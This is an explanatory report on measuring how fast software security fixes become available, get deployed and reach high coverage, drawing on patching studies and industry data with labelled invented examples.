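# Time to availability, deployment and coverage as separate measures of defensive speed

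## What do availability, deployment and coverage each measure?

Defensive speed is the time defenders need to protect themselves after a threat appears. People use the phrase for several intervals, which can differ by months or years. A vaccine can pass its trials long before most people have had a dose. A software company can publish a patch for a security flaw while many computers still run the flawed version.

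The three measures of time all start when a threat becomes known. *Time to availability* ends when a working defence exists and people can obtain it. *Time to deployment* ends when defenders have rolled the defence out, which this report takes to be when half of the exposed systems have it, unless a source uses another mark. *Time to coverage* ends when a stated high share of the exposed systems, such as 95%, has protection. Exposed systems are all those that the attack could harm if nobody did anything, including the ones their owners have forgotten. *Coverage* on its own is the share of exposed systems that has protection on a given day.

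An AI system that writes a repair in minutes shortens the time to availability. The times to deployment and coverage also depend on what happens afterwards on other people's machines. Software is a good example of the difference because researchers can often see which version of a program a computer has and when that version changed.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do what the software's makers did not intend. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes its life as a series of states. A vulnerability is born when the flawed software first reaches users, discovered when somebody notices that the flaw matters for security, and disclosed when the discoverer tells a wider audience, such as the maker or a public mailing list. The maker corrects the flaw, usually with a patch, which is a software change that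 removes it. News of the vulnerability spreads widely. Somebody also writes an exploit, a program or method that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage, and packages it so that people with little skill can use it. Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, but correction, publicity and packaged attacks can follow in any order. The vulnerability dies when the number of systems it can still harm becomes insignificant.

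One of their cases, a flaw in a program called phf, gives dates for these states. Phf came with two web servers of the 1990s and let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. It failed to filter the line-break character out of what visitors typed, so an attacker could append commands and the server would run them. Jennifer Myers disclosed the flaw on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had published instructions for correcting it. The first known attack script appeared in June. Reported break-ins rose steeply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998. Judged only by the date of the correction, the defence would have seemed quick.

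The phf flaw had a correction before the attacks began in earnest. By contrast, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines a zero-day vulnerability as one with no publicly released fix, and traces the name to the number of days the software's maker has known about the flaw. Time to exploit is the interval from disclosure or patch to the first known attack, so it is negative when the attack comes first.

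Installation, the last step, depends on who runs the software. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, distinguishes when a fix is ready, when the public knows and when the fix is in place. Customers who run the software themselves normally have to learn of a fix before they can install it. The maker of an online service also runs the machines, so it can install a fix as soon as it is finished, and the three intervals can shrink to nearly the same length.

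A fix can also pass through more than one company before it reaches users. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component, such as a chip's driver, has a fix, but the companies that build the component into their products have not yet passed it on. Such a fix is not available in the sense used here, because phone users cannot get it. Google Project Zero (2025) lists the date of a fix and the date of the first known protected device in separate columns. It reported one flaw to Samsung on 1 September 2025. The table lists the flaw as fixed on 7 October, 36 days after the report, and the first known protected device, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, on 28 October, 57 days after the report. For many other flaws in the table, the second date is "Unknown".

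### Three intervals on one curve

A survival curve shows all three intervals at once. The method comes from medicine, where the curve tracks the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis. For a vulnerability, it tracks S(*t*), the share of exposed systems still unprotected on day *t*, so coverage on that day is 1 − S(*t*).

Take an invented example with 10,000 exposed systems. The threat becomes known on day 0 and the maker releases a patch on day 3.

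| Day (invented) | Still unprotected, S(*t*) | Systems unprotected | What the day marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | Threat becomes known |
| 3 | 100% | 10,000 | Time to availability |
| 30 | 50% | 5,000 | Time to deployment |
| 400 | 5% | 500 | Time to coverage (95%) |

On day 3 the defence is available but protects nobody. The survival curve, which shows the share of systems still unprotected, then drops quickly and flattens. The half-life, the time in which half of the unprotected systems become protected, is 27 days at first but averages about 111 days after day 30. As a result, coverage in the example reaches 95% at day 400, whereas at the early pace it would have done so at about day 120. The early slope of a survival curve is therefore a poor predictor of its tail, and time to deployment alone is little help in estimating time to coverage.

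Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, studied ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers and separated two delays. The "patching delay" runs from disclosure to the release of the patch, and the "deployment delay" runs from the release until every vulnerable copy has the patch. The end of the patching delay corresponds to availability. They dated it by the first day a patched version appeared on a user's computer, which is stricter than relying on the software maker's stated release date.

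They also marked the points at which 50%, 90% and 95% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. The time needed to patch a share α is the day the curve falls to 1 − α, or t_α = S⁻¹(1 − α) in their notation. For 95% in the invented example, that is S⁻¹(0.05), or day 400. Their deployment delay starts at the patch, so it is the gap between two of the intervals defined above. The patching delay must be added to it before it can be compared with a figure that counts from disclosure.

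### Why nobody sees the last system patched

Nappa and colleagues' curve marks 95% and ends at completion, but they measured only the 95% point. They called completion "difficult to define" because nobody can observe every vulnerable computer on the internet.

Each measurement method misses a different group of installations. A network scan finds servers, which answer when another computer contacts them, but not a document reader on a laptop. An update service's logs leave out computers whose owners have switched updates off, which is common in companies. A popular website's records show each visitor's browser version but not browsers that people installed and stopped using. Nappa and colleagues used antivirus software's reports about the files on each disk, which let them see dormant programs, but only on the computers of customers who had agreed to share data.

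Computers also stop reporting before anyone knows whether they got the patch, for example because the owner removes the antivirus program or replaces the operating system. Researchers handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each computer only while it reports. In another invented example, ten computers start out unpatched. Four install the patch, so S falls to 0.6. Two of the remaining six then stop reporting. One of the other four installs the patch, and S becomes 0.6 × ¾ = 0.45. Treating the two lost computers as permanently unpatched would have given 0.5, and leaving them out from the start would have given 0.375. The estimator assumes that lost computers would have been patched at the same rate as those that kept reporting. If owners tend to neglect the computers that stop reporting, the true curve lies higher.

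Some old copies of software are hardly ever removed. Printer drivers used to install an old version of Adobe Reader so that customers could open the manual, and saved images of virtual machines also contain old programs. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that administrators can never patch every system at risk, and that vulnerabilities disappear partly because people retire the machines. A figure for time to coverage therefore needs to state the percentage covered, and full patching has seldom been observed across the whole internet.

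### When the clock starts

"The moment a threat becomes known" does not specify who has to know, so it could mean discovery, public disclosure or the first known attack. Public disclosure is the most practical default for software because others can check its date. Discovery would be the natural start, but its date is often unknowable because the discoverer may never tell anyone. The first known attack is perhaps the most relevant to a defender, but it depends on somebody noticing.

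Suppose that in the first invented example someone had found the flaw 60 days before disclosure, and that the first attack came 10 days after it. The same events then give three sets of figures:

| Clock starts at (invented) | Time to availability | Time to deployment | Time to coverage (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 63 days | 90 days | 460 days |
| Disclosure | 3 days | 30 days | 400 days |
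| First attack | −7 days | 20 days | 390 days |

Starting the clock at a different event shifts all three measures by the same number of days, so the gaps between them stay at 27 and 370 days, but their ratios change. Deployment takes ten times as long as availability when counted from disclosure, but less than one and a half times as long when counted from discovery. It is safest to compare two defences in days, and only when both are timed from the same event.

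Disclosure also happens in stages. Under the trial policy that Willis announced, Project Zero publicly names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw to its maker, but withholds the technical details. The maker has 90 days to fix the flaw. If it does so in time, users get another 30 days to install the patch before Project Zero publishes the details.

Published curves often use yet another starting point. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which describes data that the security firm Qualys supplied to Verizon's annual report on breaches, counts from the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. In 2025, 35% of the affected instances were still open on day 28. CISA lists a flaw only when a patch or another remedy exists, so time to availability measured from the listing is always zero or negative.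 Defenders had also closed 12.1% of the instances in 2025 before the listing.

Many firms measure patching time from the day their own scanner finds the flaw on a machine. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, a 2019 study of company networks, did this, so each finding had its own day 0. The method suits a manager who wants to know how fast a team works, but it leaves out the days between disclosure and the scan, as well as machines that nobody scans. If a scanner reaches a laptop three weeks after disclosure and a technician patches it nine days later, the recorded time is nine days, although the laptop remained vulnerable for thirty days after disclosure.

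### Which systems count, and what counts as protected

Coverage is a percentage of all exposed systems, but owners can count only the systems they know about. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its guide to patch management that a comprehensive inventory of an organisation's machines and software "may be impossible to achieve". In the invented population of 10,000, suppose that owners have listed 9,000 systems and forgotten the other 1,000, which nobody patches. When 95% of the listed systems have the patch, owners can truthfully report 95%, but coverage of all exposed systems is 85.5%. The denominator should also include systems that cannot take a patch, such as old equipment whose maker no longer supports it.

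In the security industry, "coverage" can also mean the share of dangerous vulnerabilities that a firm has fixed, which is how the Cyentia Institute uses it. If exploits exist for 100 of a firm's vulnerabilities and the firm has fixed 15 of them, its coverage is 15%. That measure counts many vulnerabilities within one organisation, whereas coverage as defined above measures protection against one threat across all exposed systems. A firm could score 100% on Cyentia's measure while half of the world's systems remained open to a given attack.

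The numerator also depends on which stage of patching is counted. The maker offers the patch, the computer downloads it, the installer puts it on the disk, and the program begins to run the new code, sometimes only after a restart. NIST tells organisations to confirm that a patch is installed and has taken effect, which may require restarting the program, rebooting the machine or changing a setting. Nappa and colleagues counted download and installation but did not check whether the user had restarted. Their figure will therefore be lower than a count of patches offered and higher than a count of programs running the new code.

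One computer can also hold several copies of the same flaw. Adobe Reader shipped with its own copy of the code that played Flash content, so someone who updated the Flash plug-in could still have the old code in Reader. In *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching*, a plain-language account of the 2015 study he co-wrote, Dumitraș points out that these users may wrongly believe they have fixed the problem. An attacker needs only one vulnerable copy, so a computer counts as protected only when no copy that an attacker can reach is still vulnerable.

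A mitigation blocks an attack without removing the vulnerability, for example through a firewall rule or by disabling the affected feature. NIST recommends having one ready for emergencies in which no patch exists yet or the patch is faulty. A working mitigation counts towards availability and coverage just as a patch does, so studies that record only patches can understate protection. Nappa and colleagues acknowledge that an unpatched computer may have other defences.

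Coverage can also fall, for instance when a user uninstalls the patch, an administrator restores an old backup, or a device is reset to its factory settings. A survival curve of unpatched computers cannot show this, since by definition it never rises. Nappa and colleagues, for example, counted a computer as no longer vulnerable from its first patched installation onward.

Two sources can both measure from detection and still report different times if they count different units. Abbasi reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure for 2025. Verizon's report on the same year, as quoted by the security news outlet CyberScoop, gives a median of 43 days from detection until a vulnerability is "fully patched". Most likely, the 9-day figure describes single instances, while the 43-day figure measures the time until an organisation has fixed every instance it found.

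## How far apart are the three intervals for software fixes?

Software makers tend to publish a fix within days of a flaw's disclosure. It then takes two weeks to nine months for half of the exposed systems to install it, and the last few per cent often still lack it when researchers stop measuring. These ranges come from Nappa and colleagues, who measured all three intervals on the same computers. Their data end in 2012, so newer figures are needed to show what has changed since.

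### Ten Windows programs, 2008 to 2012

The study followed 1,593 vulnerabilities that became public between 2008 and 2012 in ten programs, including browsers, Microsoft Word and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Software makers often fix several flaws at once, so 408 updates covered all 1,593. The data came from 8.4 million computers that ran Symantec's antivirus software, 56% of them in the United States.

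For 77% of the vulnerabilities, the first patched copy appeared on a computer within seven days before or after disclosure, and for 92% within thirty. Adobe and Microsoft typically published the patch and the announcement on the same day. The table gives the median number of days for each program and, beside each median, the share of updates that reached that stage before the data ended.

| Program | First patched copy, days after disclosure | Days to 50% of computers | Days to 90% of computers |
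|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | −1 | 15 (100% of updates) | 246 (93%) |
| Thunderbird | 2 | 27 (94%) | 129 (35%) |
| Firefox | −5.5 | 36 (91%) | 179 (39%) |
| Word | 0 | 79 (100%) | 799 (50%) |
| Safari | 1 | 123 (100%) | 651 (23%) |
| Adobe Reader | 0 | 188 (90%) | 219 (13%) |
| Opera | 0.5 | 228 (100%) | never |
| Flash Player | 0 | 247 (59%) | 689 (5%) |
| Quicktime | 1 | 268 (93%) | 997 (7%) |
| Wireshark | 4 | never | never |

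The figures in a row can cover different sets of updates, so the gap between them isn't necessarily the time an update took to go from one percentage to the next. For Adobe Reader, the 188 days to 50% are based on nine in ten updates, but the 219 days to 90% on only the 13% that ever reached it.

Across all ten programs, 78% of updates reached half of the vulnerable computers, 37% reached 90% and 26% reached 95% (the paper's conclusion gives 28% for the last). Some of the updates that fell short had been out for only a few months when the data ended and would have gone on to reach more computers. Lack of time does not explain the results for Wireshark, which people had to update by hand. None of its updates had reached half of the computers by the end of 2012, not even those for flaws from 2008. So time to availability was close to zero, time to deployment ranged from two weeks to nine months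 in nine of the programs, and about three in four updates had not reached coverage when the data ended.

Fixes became available more slowly when two programs shared the same flawed code. Nappa and colleagues found 80 such vulnerabilities. The median gap between the two programs' patches was 11 days, and the longest was 118. Once the first patch is out, an attacker can compare the patched program with its old version, identify the flaw, and exploit it in the other program before that program has a patch.

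They also checked how many computers were protected by the time an exploit appeared. They could date exploits for 54 of the vulnerabilities, using Symantec's records of real attacks and a public collection of exploits. In the median case, at most 14% of computers were protected. The true share was probably lower, because exploits tend to exist for a while before anybody records them. The 14% also includes computers whose users happened to have gone back to an older version without the flaw. For 12 of the 13 exploits dated from the attack records, more than half of the computers were still vulnerable.

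Patching speed depended on the user as well as the program. Nappa and colleagues identified 369 computers that probably belonged to security analysts, judging by the specialist tools installed on them. Half of the vulnerable computers in this group were patched within a median of 18 days, compared with 45 days for all users. Updates that installed silently reached half of vulnerable computers about one and a half times as fast as those that waited for the user.

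### Why the last 5% took another 100 days

Nappa and colleagues plotted the distribution of times updates took to reach each mark. The times to 90% and 95% formed two humps, but the times to 50% did not. One group of updates reached 90% and 95% within about 150 days of the patch. The other group's times began only after day 200 for 90% and after day 300 for 95%. This gap is the basis for the paper's remark about "100 additional days" for 5% more computers.

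The figure is rough because it measures the distance between the starts of two humps, and may not match the time any particular update waited. It is probably also too low, because 11 out of every 37 updates that reached 90% had not reached 95% when the data ended.

They took the delay as a sign that patching slows down over time. It can slow down without any owner becoming slower. Suppose, in an invented example, that 80% of the computers update themselves and have a half-life of 10 days, while the other 20% have neglectful owners and a half-life of 200 days. The share still unprotected on day *t* is then

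S(*t*) = 0.8 × 2^(−*t*/10) + 0.2 × 2^(−*t*/200).

This mixture reaches 50% coverage on day 14, 90% on day 200 and 95% on day 400. After the first two months, nearly everyone still uncovered is in the neglectful group, so coverage grows at that group's pace.

A mixture like this could also produce the two humps. If the neglected computers make up only 4% of the total, the update reaches 95% on day 58, almost entirely through the self-updating computers. If they make up 20%, it reaches 95% only after three-quarters of the neglected computers have updated. Small differences in the size of the neglected group therefore make large differences in time to coverage. Nappa and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what they found on the disks: old copies that people had installed and stopped opening, and programs whose updates somebody had switched off and forgotten. They advised software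 makers to run the updater as a background service that searches the whole disk for old copies, whether or not anyone opens the program.

### Repairs after Code Red, Slapper and Heartbleed

Before this study, most measurements came from scans of servers. Nappa and colleagues summarise several of these, all of which show a burst of repairs followed by very few.

In 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), spread through Microsoft's web server software. Moore and colleagues drew a random sample every day from the machines it had first infected and found that owners patched slowly. Two weeks later the worm began to spread again, and a wave of patching followed.

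Rescorla studied a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, the software many servers use for encryption, and saw one wave of patching after the disclosure and another after the Slapper worm, which used the flaw. In each wave, most of the patching took place within two weeks and almost none after a month. Rescorla modelled the patching as exponential decay at a rate of 0.11 per day, S(*t*) = e^(−0.11*t*), which gives a half-life of ln 2 / 0.11 = 6.3 days. At that constant rate, coverage would reach 95% after ln 20 / 0.11 = 27 days, but patching died down while many servers were still vulnerable. Chrome's figures don't fit a constant rate either. The median time to 50% coverage was 15 days, which implies about 50 days to 90% coverage (3.3 half-lives), but the median time to 90% was 246 days.

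Fixes for later server flaws spread no faster. A flaw disclosed in 2008 in Debian's version of OpenSSL had made servers generate bad encryption keys. Six months after the disclosure, 30% of the affected servers were still vulnerable, and much of the slow improvement came simply from certificates expiring. Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw, affected 1.4 million servers and was heavily publicized. Owners responded faster than they had in 2008, but more than half of the affected servers were still vulnerable three months later.

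### Recent figures from Qualys

The largest recent dataset comes from *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) by Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners. It covers 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and the data include only flaws that CISA lists as under attack. The table gives the share of records still open after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October, and the last column is calculated from the 2025 figures.

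| Days since listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 | Half-life since the row above, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 317 days |

In 2024 these organisations almost reached 95% coverage after a year. In 2025 they fell well short, with about 47 million records still open. Patching had almost stopped by then, with the open share falling only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. If the open share kept falling at the same proportional rate, coverage would reach 95% nearly three years after the listing.

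Qualys also tracked a single flaw, Follina, which let attackers take over Windows computers through a malicious Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. 79% of them were unpatched a week after disclosure, and 42% after 23 days. About 65 machines were still unpatched on day 91, and 15 after a year. Coverage therefore reached 95%, with about 20 machines left to patch, sometime between the third month and the twelfth.

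Qualys blames the 2025 setback on volume. Records of exploited flaws grew from 296 million to 527 million in one year, while the median time to close one stayed at 9 days. That explanation is plausible, but Qualys sells the automation it recommends. It also attributes part of the longer-term growth to a broader set of organisations, so some of the change may come from which organisations the data covers.

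According to Abbasi, Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching that depends on human approval. In each of the four years, between 58% and 63% of records were still open a week after detection. This consistency shows how companies work now, but it is weak evidence of a limit on how fast they could patch. On laptops and desktops, where automatic patching is common, Qualys found medians under 14 days even for flaws with more than 12 million records.

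### Why the medians run from 9 to 87 days

In Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations in the year to October 2025, the median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, those organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%.

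The median may have risen by less than it appears. GreyNoise (2025), a security firm's summary of Verizon's previous report, gives a median of 32 days for edge devices (equipment such as firewalls that connects a company's network to the internet) and 38 days for all exploited flaws. If those figures are right, the like-for-like increase is 5 days, not 11. The drop from 38% to 26% is a like-for-like comparison, and it is more worrying than the rise in the median.

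The 43-day median most likely covers only the flaws that were fully fixed. If just 26% were, a median over all the flaws could hardly be 43 days.

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, reports the longest median. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, October 2026) gives its median patching times as 87 days for flaws known to be under attack and 107 days for the rest. The data came from Bitsight, a firm that rates companies' security largely from what is visible on the internet. They date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years. Moody's warned that patching times may have changed since.

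These figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What makes up one case | Clock starts at | Unfixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 9 days | One flaw on one machine | Detection by a scanner | Left out |
| Qualys, 13 days | One flaw on one machine | CISA's listing | Left out |
| Verizon, 43 days | One flaw on all of an organisation's machines | Detection | Probably left out |
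| Moody's, 87 days | One flaw in Bitsight's data | Disclosure | Apparently included |

Counting organisations instead of machines can by itself account for much of the gap between 9 and 43 days. If each machine has a half-life of 9 days and owners patch machines independently of each other, an organisation with one affected machine has an even chance of finishing by day 9. With *n* machines, the chance that all of them have the patch by day *t* is (1 − 2^(−*t*/9))^*n*, which reaches one half on day 35 for ten machines and on day 44 for twenty. Owners patch each machine at the same rate in every case, but an organisation with more machines tends to take longer because it finishes only when its last machine has the patch.

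Moody's median also includes the days between disclosure and the first scan. The companies differ too, since Qualys' customers have paid for a scanner and probably patch faster than the average company.

Of the four medians, the 87-day figure is closest to time to deployment as defined here. It is measured from disclosure, and Poireault describes half of the flaws as still unfixed after three months. None of the medians measures time to coverage. The nearest recent evidence for that is the Qualys curve, which was still below 95% after a year.

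### Which systems wait longest

Not all browsers live up to their reputation for fast patching. Over the same years, patches reached half of installations in 15 days for Chrome, 123 for Safari and 228 for Opera. Chrome had updated itself automatically since its first version, whereas Safari's updater asked the user. The delivery method seems to affect patching speed more than the type of program does.

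Company data show the same split on a larger scale. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* puts the half-life of a vulnerability at 36 days on Microsoft systems and 369 days on network appliances, such as routers and firewalls. These figures are several years old and cover all vulnerabilities, including those nobody attacked. After a year, about 15% of flaws remained on Microsoft and Apple computers, and considerably more on Linux and Unix systems. Cyentia attributes the differences to the fact that some machines can take patches automatically, while others need testing, a risk assessment and manual installation.

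Verizon's figures for edge devices look much better than Cyentia's 369 days, but they cover only exploited flaws. In GreyNoise's summary, organisations fully fixed 54% of exploited edge flaws, against 38% of all exploited flaws. However, nearly a third of the edge flaws had not been fixed on any device, the worst result of any group. Companies seem to patch these devices either promptly or not at all. The average time to patch is correspondingly long. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation*, Scott Caveza of the security firm Tenable put it at 209 days for 17 edge-device flaws.

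Attackers now target neglected network devices more often. Eclypsium (2026), which sells security for such hardware, reports that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches were involved in 5% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 1.5% a year earlier. A change in how Verizon classifies cases explains part of the increase. Ordinary security software often does not run on these devices.

Servers and other infrastructure take even longer to fix. Qualys looked at 52 exploited flaws with well-documented attacks, a sample that probably favours famous flaws. The median time to fix was 116 days for a flaw in the backup software Veeam and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications. It was 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, the operating system of many Cisco routers and switches, and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. Qualys attributes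 the delays to manual updates, the downtime patches require, and rules that allow changes only at set times. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) compares product categories by the share of affected machines that still lacked a fix for an exploited flaw. Development tools had the highest share, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely. Nearly every category was above 50%.

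How quickly a flaw is patched seems to depend more on the kind of system than on the urgency of the flaw. Moody's found that flaws under attack were patched only 20 days sooner than the rest, while Cyentia found a gap of 333 days between Microsoft systems and network appliances. Cyentia also found that companies fixed the least severe flaws fastest and that flaws with the maximum severity score were among the slowest to be fixed. The score probably matters less than whether the flaw is on a laptop that updates overnight or on a server that people are reluctant to restart.

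The problem is worse for industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and production lines, because installing a patch can mean stopping the process. Operators usually wait for planned maintenance, which may be months away, and many put a firewall in front of the controller in the meantime.

When a flaw is found in a product that no longer receives updates, a patch may never be released, so even the first interval may never end. Coverage can then increase only as owners replace the machine, disconnect it or shield it with something else. In Cyentia's curves for different versions of Windows, vulnerabilities disappear quickly from new versions, more slowly from versions on paid or extended support, and hardly at all from unsupported ones.

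## Why do headline deployment speeds overstate protection?

Chrome updates without asking users, but two studies found very different update speeds. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) found that 97% of active Chrome browsers had the newest version 21 days after its release. Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome's security updates took a median of 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers and 447 days to reach 95%.

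Most of the gap comes from which copies each study counted. Duebendorfer, who worked at Google, and Frei used the logs of Google's web servers, which record the version number a browser sends with each page request. They counted each browser once a day and calculated the share running the newest version among all browsers of the same major version that visited Google that day. A copy that nobody opened on day 21 is therefore missing from that day's figure. A new user's copy of Chrome, downloaded on day 20, is included and raises the share without replacing an old copy.

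Nappa and colleagues also counted dormant copies, which people seldom opened, and they give this as the main reason for the disagreement. If 97% of active copies have the update on day 21 and no dormant copy does, coverage of all copies falls below 90% once more than about 7% of them are dormant. The studies also cover different years, so dormant copies may not explain the whole gap.

The 97% figure is more relevant for a malicious website that attacks whichever browser opens it. It is wrong for an attack that can start an old program, and it leaves out people stuck on an older major version. The effect is clearer for Safari, where the newest version had at most 53% of active users after 21 days. Its share dropped to 33% when Apple began to require a recent version of the Mac operating system. People with Mac OS X 10.3 couldn't install anything newer than Safari 1.3, so the Safari 3 figures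 exclude them.

### The computers that never asked for an update

An often-repeated figure is that 80% of Windows users receive a patch within 24 hours. It comes from *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006), which analysed requests that computers sent to Microsoft's update servers over three days in January 2006. About 117 million internet addresses appeared on the first day, 22 million new ones on the second and 11 million on the third. The 80% is the first day's share of the three-day total, rounded up from 78%.

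The figure therefore describes how soon computers checked for updates, and only those that checked at some point in the three days. If the log had run longer and recorded another 30 million addresses, the first day's share would have been 65%. Counting addresses is also a poor way to count computers, because thousands of a company's computers can share one address. The busiest address in the log had about 240,000.

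Another result in the study is closer to a real deployment speed. Microsoft released a security patch on the second day of the log, and by the end of that day fewer than 20% of the computers that asked for updates still needed it. But the log still leaves out computers whose owners had turned off automatic updates and computers that stayed off for all three days, and those owners probably patched more slowly. Gkantsidis and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of people installing Service Pack 2, the 2004 release that turned automatic updates on by default, had the latest patches beforehand.

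By one estimate, only about 20% of computers were always online. Even a system that sent out patches instantly would have reached about one computer in five at once and had to wait for the others to connect.

Active devices can be badly out of date too. Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020), in *Who's left behind?*, studied requests to a content delivery network, whose servers deliver web pages and files for many sites. On some platforms, up to 25% of requests came from software more than 100 days out of date, and in every country at least 10% came from software more than three months out of date. Chrome's 97% was unusually high even for a program in daily use.

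### Averages that leave out the open cases

Companies often report a mean time to fix, and usually calculate it from closed cases only. Suppose a company has 100 systems with the same flaw. Its technicians fix 60 of them in 10 days on average and never fix the other 40. The mean time to fix is 10 days, but coverage is 60%. The 40 unfixed systems don't affect the mean because they have no repair time to include.

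The mean can even get worse as coverage improves. If the technicians had fixed only the 30 easiest systems, in 5 days on average, the mean would have been 5 days and coverage 30%. If they fixed the 40 neglected systems on day 400, coverage would rise to 100% and the mean to 166 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* similarly warns that a company can improve its mean by quickly fixing easy flaws while the hard, high-risk ones stay open.

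A survival curve avoids this by counting the open cases. Suppose the technicians fixed 20 systems on each of days 5, 10 and 15, which gives the same 10-day mean. The share still unprotected is then 80% after day 5, 60% after day 10 and 40% from day 15 onwards. The half-life is 15 days, and there is no time to 95% coverage because coverage stops at 60%.

Treating each open case as if it had closed on the day of the analysis makes the mean depend on the date of the analysis. For the invented company, analysis on day 30 gives a mean of 18 days and analysis on day 60 gives 30 days, though nobody has repaired anything in between. The Cyentia Institute compared the methods on 1,000 records, 750 of them closed and 250 open. Using the closed cases alone, the median was 20 days and the mean 70. Treating the open cases as closed gave a median of 24 days and a mean of 108. The survival curve showed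 that about 36% of the flaws were still open after three months, which no one would expect from either median.

Real data can differ far more than the invented case. *Time-to-Patch Metrics*, by Voicu and Fouque, analyses systems at the software company Elastic, including a non-production environment without automated patching. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* covers flaws found in penetration tests, in which security experts attack a company's systems with its permission.

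| Data | Time to fix | Still open or never fixed | Half-life, open cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | 10 days (mean) | 40% | 15 days |
| Elastic, non-production | 5 days (median) | 61% | 527 days |
| Cobalt, all findings | 67 days | 52% | 3.2 years |

For serious findings alone, Cobalt reports a time to fix of 50 days and a half-life of 104 days. The gap is much smaller than for all findings because companies eventually fix more of the serious flaws.

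Percentages, like averages, can be misleading. Voicu and Fouque report that in Elastic's well-run production environment, 83% of the flaws closed in one month had been open for no more than 30 days. This figure leaves out every flaw still open, so it doesn't measure coverage after a month. Their survival curve for the same environment, based on six months of data, shows about 54% of flaws still open on day 33. Taking the snapshot just before the monthly round of patching also lowered the median age of the flaws from about 33 days to about 19, although the process had not changed.

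The mean repair time can be longer than the half-life. Empirical Security gives a mean of 183 days and a half-life of 159 for more than 500 firms, probably because a few very slow repairs pull the mean up. But a single number doesn't show how many flaws stay open much longer. In Qualys' data on critical exploited flaws in 2025, 33% of instances were still open after 21 days, the average repair time, and 12% after 90 days.

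Survival analysis puts the 40 open systems back into the count, but it cannot include forgotten systems that never entered the data.

### Several copies of the same flaw

Copies of one flaw can be patched at different speeds. Schneier (2015), in *Research on Patch Deployment*, reprints the researchers' account of a 2011 flaw in Flash code that Adobe Reader shared with Flash Player. Patching began 3 days after disclosure for Flash Player and 9 days after for Reader. The Reader update took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Attackers used the flaw often that year, through both Flash files and PDFs.

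Suppose every computer has two programs that need patching, and 90% of computers have the patch for one and 70% have the patch for the other. The share with both patches must lie between 60% and 70%, and is 63% if the two are independent. Using the 90% figure as the share of protected computers therefore counts at least 20% of all computers as safe when they are not.

Nappa and colleagues found this kind of duplication on half of the computers in their study, which had Flash both as a browser plug-in and inside Adobe Air, a program that runs web applications on the desktop. They also built two attacks to show that forgotten copies are dangerous. In one, the user has a current Flash plug-in but an old copy of Air. The attacker sends a video file, which opens in a player that runs on Air, and the old Flash code inside Air runs the exploit.

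The other attack starts with a Firefox add-on that looks harmless. Once installed, the add-on finds an old copy of Adobe Reader on the disk, overwrites the current version's library with the vulnerable one, and then makes the browser load a malicious PDF. This attack is harder to carry out because the victim has to install the add-on first. Both attacks show that lack of use is a poor reason to leave a copy out of the count, though they depend on Adobe software and don't prove that a dormant copy of Chrome is equally dangerous.

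### Patches that wait for a restart or come undone

In 2009 Chrome checked for updates every five hours, then downloaded and installed them without involving the user. The new code took effect only when the user restarted the browser, which Chrome didn't remind them to do. Duebendorfer and Frei point out that people could keep running the old version for days or weeks after the new one was installed. Counting downloads or installations would therefore overstate how many people were protected.

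Google's logs did not have this problem because they recorded the version that was running. Nappa and colleagues counted installations, so their Chrome figures, though slower than Google's, may still make patching look a little too fast.

Some patches disappear after they have taken effect. Internet cafés and test laboratories often run software from a read-only image, a saved copy of the whole system, so every restart brings back the old browser. Similarly, Voicu and Fouque describe new cloud servers at Elastic that started from an outdated image and could contain flaws already 100 days old on their first day.

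Fixed machines can become vulnerable again. Tenable found that by October 2022, Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component built into many Java programs, had returned on 29% of vulnerable machines after their owners had fully removed it.

Coverage stays below 100% if patched systems keep becoming vulnerable again. Suppose that each month 3% of protected systems lose their patch, while owners repair half of the unprotected ones. Coverage *c* settles where the two flows balance, 0.03*c* = 0.5(1 − *c*), which gives about 94%. The share of systems patched at least once would still approach 100%.

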